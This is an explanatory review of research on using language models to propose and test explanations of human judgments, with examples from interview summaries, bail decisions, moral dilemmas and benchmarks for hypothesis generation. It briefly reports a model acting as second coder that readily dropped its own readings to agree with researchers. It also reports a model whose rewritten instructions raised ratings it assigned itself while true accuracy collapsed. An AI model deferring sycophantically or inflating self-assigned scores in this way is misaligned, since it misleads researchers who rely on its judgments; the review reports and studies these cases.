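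Information can get lost when a language model summarizes interviews, as a trial at Oxford illustrates. *Can AI understand feminist discourse?* (Mulcahy and Whittingdale, 2026) describes using ChatGPT Edu to draft 17 summaries for an oral history of the Rape Crisis movement in England and Wales. Writing good summaries by hand took about two days per interview. The model was good at facts such as where people were born and went to school.

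The model did worse with one activist's account of why women of colour need specialist services. The researchers' summary lists racism, misogyny, patriarchy and capitalism among the conditions in which rape occurs, and mentions intersectionality, the idea that such inequalities combine. The model wrote of "the social crossroads where harm is produced" and didn't use the word "intersectionality", although that word or "intersectional" appears 47 times in the interview. Mulcahy and Whittingdale blame bias in the model's training material. But the word must have appeared there often, so the model probably didn't lack the concept. It may have paraphrased a technical term into something vaguer. One passage can't settle the cause, but it clearly shows the model replacing a speaker's own term.

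Others defend a limited role for AI. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) reply to the open letter that rejecting AI completely reflects a misunderstanding of how researchers currently use it and could stop methods from developing. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh (2026) shares the worries about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. This distinction matters here because researchers give up deciding what the study is about if a model writes the themes, but not if it only searches for passages they may have overlooked. The debate has also reached management research, with *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*, Murray's (2026) October editorial in the journal *Organization Science*.

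Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) interviewed twenty qualitative researchers for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* and found that many saw models as promising conversation partners or second coders. But a second coder is useful only if it will defend a different reading. In the German study of research papers, human coders discussed their disagreements, while the model quickly accepted the researchers' suggestions and abandoned its own. Agreement reached this way adds little to the researcher's original judgment. The model also often chose an obviously wrong category when it could have used the "n/a" option for unclear cases.

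Fusaroli (2026), in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, proposes using disagreements between models and experts to re-examine the codebook. In November 2026, 17 participants at a workshop in Denmark had models code conversations between caregivers and children, some of them autistic, for conversational repair. Repair is how people deal with problems of hearing or understanding, for example by asking "what?" Fusaroli wanted the model to add "cognitive friction", making researchers think harder about their categories. A model that applies a codebook literally may disagree with an expert because the expert is following an unwritten rule, because the codebook has a gap, or because the transcript doesn't contain enough information to decide. Researchers can then revise the codebook or accept that the case is unclear.

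This approach doesn't require the model to be right, and it leaves interpretation to the researcher. The teacher study gives some reason to expect it to work, since the expert sided with the models on 12 codes that the models and the human coders had applied differently. But it can only expose assumptions that the model and the researcher don't share. If both code the mother who stopped ringing the school as "parental disengagement", no disagreement will prompt the researcher to reread what she said.

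## Explanations of jail decisions and choices scored without a language model

Unlike interviews, court decisions and laboratory choices provide outcomes to test an explanation against. With enough of these on record, researchers can score an explanation with ordinary statistics or by running a program, so no language model has to judge whether it fits. This avoids the checker's bias, but the proposers still have priors, even when they are people.

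### What judges respond to in a face

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for other influences on this decision in about 51,000 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They left 19,009 of these cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

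One algorithm predicted judges' jail decisions from court records, and another predicted them from the pixels of the mugshot. Neither predicted whether a defendant was dangerous. Together the two had an AUC of 0.780, and the mugshot algorithm alone had 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of jail risk, as predicted from the mugshot, 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between defendants facing violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 points.

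To find out what the algorithm had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan used people as proposers:

1. A generative network learns to produce realistic but synthetic mugshots.
2. The team gradually changes a synthetic face so that its predicted chance of jail rises or falls. In one published pair, the chance is 13% for one face and 41% for the other.
3. Online workers look at 50 such pairs, guess which face has the higher predicted risk, and learn after each guess whether they were right. They then describe the difference in words.
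4. Research assistants sort the descriptions into categories.
5. Other workers rate real mugshots for the quality that the first group named. A regression tests whether the ratings predict the algorithm's output and the judges' decisions.

The synthetic faces matter because two real people differ in many ways that have nothing to do with jail. Workers picked the jailed defendant only 51.4% of the time from pairs of real mugshots, but their accuracy reached 67% after 30 synthetic pairs. Nearly 40% of them said the faces differed in grooming.

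The team then retrained the predictor on jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, and made new pairs. This time about 22% of the comments described a heavy or full face. Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. The table gives the change in the detention rate, in percentage points, for each extra point on the nine-point rating scale:

| Named feature | On its own | Controlling for other facial features and people's guesses | Also controlling for the algorithm's prediction |
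|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Heavy-faced | −2.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that neither demographics nor existing psychology explains the two features. The table supports this for heavy faces, but for grooming, the controls remove half of the effect on judges, and the rest is not significant at the 5% level. Grooming ratings may partly measure attractiveness, which psychologists had already studied. Rated attractiveness no longer helped to predict the algorithm's output once grooming was in the regression.

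The ratings are also noisy, since two workers' grooming scores for the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. The team averaged about 11 scores per photograph in the test data, which reduces the noise, but the real link between grooming and jail could still be stronger than the measured one.

In a further experiment, workers took the role of judge and saw synthetic faces that the team had randomly made more or less groomed, or more or less heavy. They were more likely to jail defendants whose faces were less groomed or less heavy. This is good evidence that appearance can cause such decisions, although the workers weren't judges and their decisions didn't affect real defendants.

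### The priors of the people who name the difference

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried about their own proposer bias, which they call the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblots in which people see whatever is on their minds. If they had studied the faces themselves and proposed "well-groomed", nobody could have told whether the idea came from the procedure or from them. They therefore had outsiders study the faces and looked for agreement among their answers.

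Agreement doesn't fully solve the problem, because the outsiders may share a prior. The workers knew the task was about jail, and many people have some idea of what a criminal looks like. By contrast, the model that named features of headlines in HypotheSAEs wasn't shown which headlines had won.

Two results are better evidence that the images shaped the names. When the team made pairs of faces that differed in age, without telling workers how they differed, 81.5% of the descriptions concerned age or hair colour. When the faces no longer differed much in grooming, workers started to mention heaviness. A proposer that relied only on its prior would have given similar answers each time.

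The study also includes something close to a no-data baseline. The team asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on. Before seeing any photographs, the staff mentioned nothing about appearance except race. After seeing real mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. But these were experts, and the team did not ask the online workers the same question before showing them the synthetic faces, so some of those workers might have said "scruffy" without seeing any faces.

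Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that people can't name a concept they don't have. They suggest that a model like GPT-4 could eventually do the naming. The ratings and court records would still provide an independent test, but the names would come from the model's vocabulary.

### How much an explanation leaves out

An explanation can pass such a test and still account for very little. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure of how much it captures:

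completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude guess. The lowest achievable error is above zero because people faced with the same choice don't all respond alike.

One example from Fudenberg and colleagues uses 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students. For each of 50 lotteries, the students gave the smallest sure payment they would prefer to playing. The crude guess was the lottery's average payout. They took the lowest achievable error from a lookup table, which predicts each answer by averaging other answers to the same lottery.

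| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. It reduces the error from 103.81 to 67.38, while the table reduces it to 65.58. The theory therefore achieves 95% of the table's reduction: (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23. Much better predictions for these lotteries would require more information about the students, not a better formula.

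The result was very different when people tried to imitate a coin. Participants wrote strings of eight heads and tails, and the task was to predict the last one from the first seven. The better of two published theories reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.2492, while the lookup table reduced it to 0.2441. The theory was therefore only 14% complete and did not describe some patterns in the strings.

The same calculation works for the mugshots if the face algorithm stands in for the best achievable prediction. The algorithm explained 3.31% of the variation in judges' decisions, and grooming and heaviness together explained 0.61%, so these two features were about 18% complete. Adding demographics, the older psychological features and people's guesses raises this to 66%. No named feature accounts for the remaining third or so of the variation the algorithm explained, and a better algorithm would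 make that share larger.

A lookup table needs many judgments of each case, so researchers can't use one for jokes or photographs. They have to use a flexible model as the benchmark instead, as Movva and colleagues did with a reward model.

Completeness also depends on what information the researcher includes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model for each judge and found that small, readable formulas could capture their decisions, with some large differences between judges. A formula based on criminal history, age and charge could be nearly complete for court records and still miss every effect of the defendant's face on the judge.

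A theory may also score high only because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge for prospect theory. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports a second measure, restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a theory can fit synthetic data. If a theory fits invented choices as well as real ones, we learn little from its success with the real ones. The peer-review hypotheses had this weakness too, despite their 97% coverage.

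Ordinary completeness also scores a theory by its best-fitting version. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a variant of completeness that lowers the score when a theory also allows many predictions that fit badly. Verbal explanations should be scored similarly, since a phrase like "the joke is clever" has many possible readings and a checker may happen to use the one that fits.

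### Finding the errors worth explaining

Completeness measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify what a theory misses. One way to find out is to look at the cases where the theory is most wrong, but with millions of judgments, the largest errors are often due to chance.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compare the theory with a flexible model's predictions instead of with the raw data. Suppose that each judgment is y = f(x) + noise, where f is the real pattern and g is the theory's prediction. The average squared error against the data is then

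average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

Only the first term on the right is worth explaining. A neural network trained on enough data can estimate f. If the estimate's error is smaller than the noise, the gap between the network and the theory is a better guide than the gap between the data and the theory.

They tried this on 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Their first theory gave each kind of character a value, then subtracted points from a group if it was crossing illegally or if the car had to swerve to save it. It predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the neural network.

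The theory's largest error against the raw data was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11% to 26% of people killed the humans. The 99.4% was almost certainly a fault in the data, but a proposer asked to explain the largest error might have produced a theory of why people would save the animals.

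The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more useful. Many involved humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The theory's two penalties added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal, so it often predicted that participants would save the animal, but most saved the human. The team added one rule that favours humans over animals and another that favours the young over the old. After four rounds of changes, the theory matched the network's 76.8%.

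Here too, people named the patterns. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this keeps out accidental patterns that make no psychological sense, but it may also keep out real patterns that nobody has thought of. The team's knowledge of the experiment clearly influenced the first round. The errors had suggested two rules, one about species and one about age, and the team added six because the experiment's designers had deliberately varied six contrasts.

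The team then tested three of their findings in new experiments, with predictions registered in advance. In all 18 comparisons, people were less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was a dog. For the second finding, that people partly excuse children who cross illegally, three of the four predicted differences appeared. For the third, about how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal, all four appeared. These results make it unlikely that the findings were due to chance.

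The method works only if the network has found the pattern. On small datasets, the simple theory predicted better than the network, so the gap between them would have been a poor guide. Economists have used a similar approach on games. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games where an algorithm predicted people's play correctly and the leading economic model did not.

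### Theories written as programs

A language model can also propose an explanation as a program that predicts choices by itself. In one example of such a choice, from *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), people can take $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92.

Suppose one program compares average payouts, which are $27 and $31.70, and predicts that 28% of people will take the sure $27. Another looks at which option usually pays more, and predicts 65%. If 60 of 100 people take the $27, each program's score is

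60 × log(predicted share) + 40 × log(1 − predicted share)

The first program scores −89.5, the second −67.8 and a coin toss −69.3, where higher is better. The second program is therefore slightly better than the coin toss and much better than the first program. No one had to judge whether "people compare average payouts" sounds right to get these scores. A full test would fit each program's adjustable numbers on some choices and score it on others.

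Castro and colleagues (2025) and Rmus and colleagues (2025) have language models write programs like these, then run the programs and fit them to human or animal behaviour. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes GeCCo, the system from Rmus and colleagues, in which the model writes a theory as a Python function, gets feedback on how well the function predicted, and revises it. GeCCo keeps every intermediate version, so a researcher can see how much the model changed its first theory in response to the data.

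*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies a similar search to repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. It uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the best-scoring programs. Neural networks can also predict the players' moves, but they are hard to interpret. The researchers weighed each program's fit against the complexity of its code, and studied the simplest programs that fitted well instead of the best-fitting ones. They treat these programs as hypotheses about how people play, not as established mechanisms.

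Programs can explain people's mistakes too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), participants attempted puzzles that required working out a rule for changing a grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited some lines of a program that solves the puzzle so that it would give that answer instead. The team collected 93,855 such programs for human answers to 723 puzzles. Running a program shows immediately whether it reproduces the mistake.

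### Discovery, recombination and memory

The programs for rock-paper-scissors draw on concepts from behavioural game theory, cognitive psychology and research on learning in groups of agents. They seem to recombine the literature more than depart from it. A new combination can still be a discovery, and human researchers work this way too. But *Toward an automated science of the mind* warns that searches led by language models inherit biases from the training data, so good fit alone doesn't show that a search went beyond familiar ideas. Fitting programs from a no-data baseline to the same choices would show how much the feedback added.

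The overview contrasts GeCCo with SPICE, which trains neural networks on behaviour and then searches for short equations that describe what the networks learned. No language model proposes the equations, so ideas from the psychology literature can't influence them that way. But SPICE covers a narrower range of possible theories, because it can only find rules that its equations can express.

A hypothesis may also fit well because the language model memorised the data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that generating hypotheses with a language model requires "no training leakage", meaning no overlap between the model's training data and the researcher's dataset. They find that models appear to have seen some economic datasets in training.

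Memorising people's choices would help a language model very little in writing a short program to predict them, because a function with four adjustable numbers can't store thousands of answers. A bigger concern is that the model may have memorised the published theory. If a paper has reported which equation best fits a well-known experiment, the model may reproduce that equation without needing the feedback. Holding out part of the same dataset doesn't help, since the published equation may have been chosen using all of it. Choices that people made after the model's training ended are a better test.

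### Two programs with the same score

Direct scoring removes the risk that a model will approve an explanation because the model shares the proposer's beliefs, but it still depends on correct scoring code. If a language model also writes that code, a program might assign a probability of 0.9 to each of two options and score well whichever one people choose. Checking that the probabilities add up to one would catch this error.

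Scoring can't find a program that nobody proposed. In the puzzle study, the team also listed every program that a single edit could produce, including changes a language model might not propose. Listing every program quickly becomes impractical as more edits are allowed. If a program has 10 lines and each line allows 50 edits, there are 500 programs with one edited line, 112,500 with two and 15 million with three.

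Two programs can also fit equally well. Suppose a person values a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, at $40. In one program, each extra dollar is worth a little less than the last, so that x dollars have a value of x^0.756. In the other, dollars keep their full value but the person treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%. Both predict $40. If the prize is $400, both predict $160, and they agree for every other prize at that probability, so even data from thousands of people choosing among such lotteries would not distinguish them.

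A 10% chance of $100 could distinguish the two programs. The first program assigns it a value of about $5, while the second would assign $15 if it treats a 10% chance as 15%. But a researcher whose language model had proposed only the first program would have no particular reason to try that lottery.

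## Tests that show whether the data shaped an explanation

Researchers test whether an explanation came from the judgments or from the proposer's prior by changing the proposer's input, or by replacing the proposer or the checker, and seeing how the explanations and their scores change.

| Test | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No-data baseline | What the proposer would write from the task description alone | If the prior is good, useful data can look useless |
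| Shuffled labels | The effect of the labels, apart from the effect of reading the texts | False patterns can make the proposer do worse than it would with no labels |
| Flipped labels | Whether the proposer follows labels that contradict its prior | The proposer may take the labels for a mistake, or just reverse its usual answer |
| Planted rules that contradict common belief | Whether the proposer can find a known rule that its prior opposes | Artificial rules may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
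| Different proposer | What is peculiar to one model | Models trained on similar text may share a prior |
| Different checker | How much a score depends on one model's reading of the explanation | A lower score doesn't reveal which checker read it correctly |
| Fresh human labels | Whether the explanation predicts new judgments | An explanation from the prior can also predict well |

### A measure of data influence

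A simple way to measure the influence of the data is to run the proposer many times with the data and many times without, then calculate for each hypothesis h

data influence(h) = (share of runs with data that include h) − (share of runs without data that include h)

If a hypothesis appears in 60% of runs with data and 10% of runs without data, the data's influence is 50 percentage points. A value near zero means the data made little difference to whether the proposer offered the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may still be true.

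It takes many runs to estimate how often a hypothesis appears with the data and how often it appears without them. Bao and colleagues ran their no-data condition 250 times, but the 20 hypotheses in their main experiment came from a single search with data. If a hypothesis from that search also appeared in 6% of the no-data runs, it could be one that the papers nearly always suggest, or one that came up by luck. Even with 50 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates can reach about 20 percentage points. Someone also has to decide which differently worded hypotheses make the same claim, preferably without knowing which condition each came from.

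### An audit of joke ratings

In an invented example, a researcher has 100 jokes, half rated high and half rated low. A model writes five hypotheses per run about what distinguishes the highly rated jokes, with 50 runs in each of four arms. The prompt contains the jokes with their ratings in the real arm and only the task description in the absent arm. The shuffled arm uses the same jokes with the ratings reassigned at random, and the flipped arm swaps the high and low ratings. The table gives the share of runs that include each hypothesis.

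| Hypothesis about highly rated jokes | Real | Absent | Shuffled | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They use wordplay | 90% | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| They consist of a conversation | 48% | 6% | 46% | 44% |
| They open like a sincere complaint | 42% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| They are obviously jokes from the first line | 2% | 4% | 4% | 34% |

Wordplay has a data influence of −2 points, so the model would have proposed it without the ratings. The conversation hypothesis has a data influence of 42 points, but it appears almost as often when the ratings are random, so the model got that idea from reading the jokes, not from the ratings. Comparing only the real and absent arms would have missed this, which is why the no-data runs for ExperiGen and peer review couldn't show what the human judgments contributed.

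Shuffling the ratings removes 38 of the complaint hypothesis's 40 points of influence. Flipping the ratings produces the opposite hypothesis, so the model was following the direction of the ratings.

Flipping labels can have little effect in one task and a large effect in another. Liu, Yu and He found that flipped labels barely changed the accuracy of written hypotheses. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models saw three past cases and then decided whether to approve a new one. Changing only the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals in every model and every set of policies tested. Following a precedent is easier than working out a general rule, so a model whose hypotheses don't change may still be reading the labels.

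### How many judgments a comparison needs

Suppose the researcher tests the best hypothesis from the real arm and the best from the absent arm on 400 held-out jokes and finds no significant difference in accuracy. This result would not show that the ratings added nothing.

Suppose also that the two explanations make different predictions on 20% of jokes. Only those jokes can separate them, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If one explanation is 2 points more accurate, it alone is right on 11% of jokes, and its rival alone is right on 9%. The number of jokes needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

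n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the power. Among 3,900 jokes, the explanations would give different predictions for about 780, and the better one would be right on only about 429 of those, compared with about 351 for the other.

With 400 jokes, the power to detect a 2-point difference is about 15%. If the explanations tied, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 4 points either way, so the tie would be weak evidence of no difference. With 308 jokes, the size of Liu, Yu and He's joke test set, the power would be about 12%. Detecting a 5-point difference would take only about 630 jokes. Showing that two equally good explanations are within 2 points of each other takes about 4,300 jokes, slightly more than detecting a 2-point difference.

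The checker can apply both explanations to all 3,900 jokes before anyone rates them, so people need to rate only the 780 or so on which the predictions differ.

This calculation compares two particular explanations. To compare proposing with data and proposing without it, researchers also need many runs of each, because a proposer may write a good hypothesis in one run and a poor one in the next.

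### Claims that a program can check

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, by Yang and Shi, applies most of these tests to claims about neural networks rather than human judgments, so it can't show how strong proposer bias is for jokes or peer reviews. But a program could check every claim exactly, which makes it easier to see what each test measures.

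The study used two public tables of results. NAS-Bench-201 records the accuracy of 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of settings for another kind of network. A typical claim was that changing one part of a network helps more when another part has a certain form. Only 11% of the possible claims were true for NAS-Bench-201 and 14% for HPOBench.

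Yang and Shi wrote down their criteria before each stage of the study. In the main test of data use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed 100 small experiments, read the results and proposed ten claims. In two control arms, it saw the same experiments with the results shuffled or withheld. Each arm had 24 runs, and each run received the score

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The probability π comes from three Claude models that rated the claim without seeing any results, and the team adjusted it to match how often such claims are true. A true claim with a π of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the score, and a false one subtracts 0.3. GPT did better with real results in all four comparisons, two on each table. The precision figures below, meaning the share of claims that were true, are partly calculated from ratios in the paper.

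| What GPT received | NAS-Bench-201: R compared with real results | NAS-Bench-201: precision | HPOBench: R compared with real results | HPOBench: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | | 50% | | 95% |
| Results withheld | −0.89 | 69% | −0.85 | 90% |
| Results shuffled | −1.40 | 19% | −1.42 | 58% |
| No experiments, but a request for 40 claims | −0.88 | 82% | −0.09 | 98% |

On HPOBench, precision was 37 points higher with real results than with shuffled ones, but only 5 points higher than with no results, so most of the 37-point gap reflects the harm done by shuffling. A proposer that relies on its data will do badly when the data are nonsense, so GPT's better performance with real results than with shuffled ones shows that it used the numbers. Comparison with the withheld arm, which had no results, tests whether the real numbers helped, and here the evidence is weaker. GPT's advantage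 in R over the withheld arm was significant under 11 of 14 ways of adjusting the panel's probabilities on NAS-Bench-201 and 12 of 14 on HPOBench, while its advantage over the shuffled arm was significant under all 14.

On NAS-Bench-201, GPT's claims were true less often when it was given real results than when it wasn't. R still rose because the panel had rated those claims unlikely. On HPOBench, asking for 40 claims worked as well as running the experiments and used about a third fewer tokens. GPT's use of the data therefore doesn't show that the data were necessary.

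On NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite problem to proposer bias, because unrepresentative data influenced its claims too much. Its precision fell from 79% without experiments to 45% with real results. In 37% of its claims, the experiments pointed in the direction that was less likely under its prior. Only 24% of those claims were true, compared with 56% of the claims on which the experiments and the prior agreed. Each experiment changed a single network, and Sonnet generalized from results that often reflected that network's peculiarities.

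The study also found that models' priors differ greatly in quality. Without seeing any results, GPT rated true claims on NAS-Bench-201 above false ones with an AUC of 0.91, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had an AUC of 0.67. If a weak model supplies the no-data baseline for a strong proposer, the strong model's prior knowledge will look like discoveries from the data.

An earlier version of the scoring produced a false result. The team asked the panel only how likely each effect was to be higher under a given condition, and treated the remaining probability as the chance that it was lower, although it also included the chance of no real difference. As a result, no true claim about a lower effect could count as surprising, and more than half of the true claims were of that kind. Three pre-registered stages found that Claude models gained from real results, but the gain largely disappeared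 once the team asked about all three outcomes. The same mistake would be easy to make with jokes, because a model that gives "wordplay helps" a low probability may think that wordplay hurts or that it makes no difference.

Yang and Shi tried many other ways of organising the pipeline, most with only eight runs each, and few did better than asking for claims directly. With eight runs, they could reliably detect only differences of about two or more surprising true claims per run, so they describe these failures as an absence of evidence.

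### Rules that researchers plant

Nobody has a table of the true reasons behind people's judgments, but researchers can invent judgments that follow a known rule and see whether a proposer finds it. HypoBench, from Liu and colleagues (the team behind *Literature Meets Data*), includes artificial datasets about college admission, shoe purchases, voting and personality. It measures

recovery = (share of the true variables found) × (average correctness of the relationships stated for them)

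If admission depends on five variables and the hypotheses mention four of them but get the relationships only half right, recovery is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Extra hypotheses that are wrong don't lower the score. GPT-4o labelled the matches, and two people checked 100 of its labels. Its chance-corrected agreement with them on whether two hypotheses concerned the same variable was 0.71, compared with 0.80 between the two people.

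Across the artificial datasets, four models recovered an average of 14% to 24% of the rules without data and 41% to 46% with HypoGeniC. The data clearly contributed, although some of the gain may come from selection.

Recovery depended heavily on difficulty. With one relevant variable and no noise, the best model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, recovered 93.8%. Its recovery fell to 40.0% with noisy outcomes and to 38.3% with irrelevant variables added. Rules that combined two variables were no harder to recover than simple ones, and two of the models did better on them. But when the rules combined more variables, even the best model recovered only 38.8%.

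The models' priors also mattered. Without seeing any data, all four models recovered more than half of the rules for the simplest versions of admission and shoe purchases. For voting and personality, they recovered less than 20%. With data, two models reached 100% on simple admission rules, while the best results for voting and personality were 66.7% and 48.3%. The no-data baseline suggests that the perfect admission scores partly reflect the models' priors.

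Liu and colleagues then reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in maths got in and those with an A did not. The reversed datasets were as complex as the originals, which separates the effect of expectation from that of difficulty. When the reversed rules were simple, every model except GPT-4o mini still found them. When they were complex, average recovery was below 15%. A model can therefore overcome its prior when a pattern is simple, but may fail to when the pattern is complex, as patterns in human judgments usually are.

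Reversing a rule tests only one of the faults described at the start. The model is given each applicant's maths grade and is already likely to propose that it matters, so it only has to reverse the direction of the effect. A rule about something people seldom mention, such as the length of a joke's title, would better test whether there are explanations the proposer never generates.

*Searching for What Matters* (October 2026) introduced OpenHypBench, a benchmark with 351 mechanisms planted in simulated data across 15 tasks. Each task has 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows. A mechanism might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase makes a customer 6 percentage points more likely to leave. The proposer isn't told how many mechanisms there are or which variables matter. To test a claim, the evaluator sets the variable to different values in the simulation and measures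 how the outcome changes, so a plausible correlation isn't enough to pass.

The team's own system, HypAgent, searches for a pattern, refines it by running code on the full dataset, then removes what it has explained and searches again. Its F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative, Claude Code. HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms, but in 69% of those cases it had found a relevant variable and then got the form or size of the effect wrong. The benchmark is strict about size, requiring claims to be within 10% of the true effect, but 87 of the misses involved the wrong form, such as a relationship that holds only for some customers. This resembles describing a real pattern in familiar words that don't quite fit it.

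Although OpenHypBench has 351 mechanisms, it is a limited test of proposer bias. Claude Opus 4.8 was instructed to write plausible candidate mechanisms, and every system tested used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model. The two models probably judge similar mechanisms plausible, so the planted mechanisms seldom conflict with the proposer's prior expectations. The comparison also lacked a condition without data, which matters because some of the mechanisms may be easy to guess from the variable names.

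### Changing the checker

HypoBench also includes seven real tasks, such as predicting which argument people find more persuasive. Liu and colleagues had each of four models write hypotheses and then had all four apply them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on cases from new sources.

| Model that wrote the hypotheses | Applied by GPT-4o mini | Applied by Qwen 2.5 | Applied by Llama 3.1 | Applied by DeepSeek-R1 Llama |
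|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 64.7 | 78.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.1 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama | 65.7 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |

Hypotheses averaged 76.1% when the model that wrote them applied them and 69.6% when another model did. GPT-4o mini scored 61.8% with no hypothesis. Its own hypotheses added 13.5 points, while those from other models added only 3 or 4. Part of this gap must come from selection, because the method keeps the hypotheses that work best for the model that wrote them. Whatever the cause, testing a hypothesis with that model alone overstates how much the wording alone helps another reader.

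A second checker can also miss a problem. Yang and Shi had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite a pipeline's instructions to earn higher ratings for novelty and quality, which Opus also assigned. The ratings rose, but precision fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the proposer and the table. For claims that Opus wrote about NAS-Bench-201, it fell from 87% to 28%. The new instructions had banned as obvious the two types of claim that were most often true. When GPT judged the same claims, it rated them more novel but lower in quality, and its total ratings stayed the same or rose slightly. Only the check against the table revealed the drop. This was one pipeline from one round of tuning, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

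For human judgments, fresh labels from people must replace the table. Researchers can use them to test whether an explanation predicts the judgments and, with a measure such as completeness, how much it leaves out. Because these labels are expensive, researchers may want to add labels from a model. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) describes a way to do this when comparing the accuracy of two models. Among other conditions, the method requires the model that supplies the labels to be equally accurate on the outputs of both.

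That condition is likely to fail when one explanation comes from a prior that the judge shares. Suppose that two explanations predict people's ratings equally well and disagree on 20% of jokes. If the judge's labels match the explanation from the shared prior in 70% of those disagreements, it will appear 8 percentage points more accurate, however many labels the judge adds.

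## Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

Researchers can change what the proposer reads or who does the proposing, or they can improve the checker's measurements.

### Clearer examples and unexplained cases

Giving the proposer more examples is the simplest remedy, but Liu, Yu and He saw no improvement when they went from 10 to 100. Clearer examples may help more. If a rule is right on 60% of ordinary jokes, you need about 230 of them to favour the rule by 100 to 1 over one that does no better than chance. If it is right on 80% of the clearest jokes, about 24 of those are enough, and they fit easily in a prompt.

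Picking the clearest cases can introduce a new pattern. The jokes with the most votes on r/Jokes come mostly from later years, when the forum was larger, so a proposer that compares the top and bottom jokes may describe a change in fashion. Drawing both groups from the same year avoids this. Xu and colleagues' covariates play a similar role in statistical selection. Extreme examples can also make a description too narrow, as happened with some of the names in HypotheSAEs.

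Another option is to show the proposer the cases that its current hypotheses get wrong, as HypoGeniC does. The model's usual explanations have already failed on these cases, so seeing them should prompt it to propose different ones. In the original tests, updating the hypotheses this way raised accuracy by about 6 to 8 points.

The failures also include cases decided by chance. Suppose a list already captures every real pattern in the votes and is right on 70% of jokes, and the other 30% are random. If asked to explain those misses, the proposer will still write something, even though there is nothing to explain. With enough votes to train a flexible model, the researcher can borrow Agrawal and colleagues' approach and show the proposer only the cases where that model confidently disagrees with the list.

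### Hiding the topic

A researcher can also remove the words that prompt a ready-made theory, so that the model can't answer from the question alone. For example, the prompt can call the two piles A and B instead of "funny" and "unfunny", and ask only how they differ. In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o similarly names a feature of headlines without being told which headlines won.

A model that isn't told the research goal can't use background knowledge about the question. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 found a planted difference nearly twice as often when they stated the goal. Without the goal, a model may describe a real difference that is irrelevant to the researcher's question.

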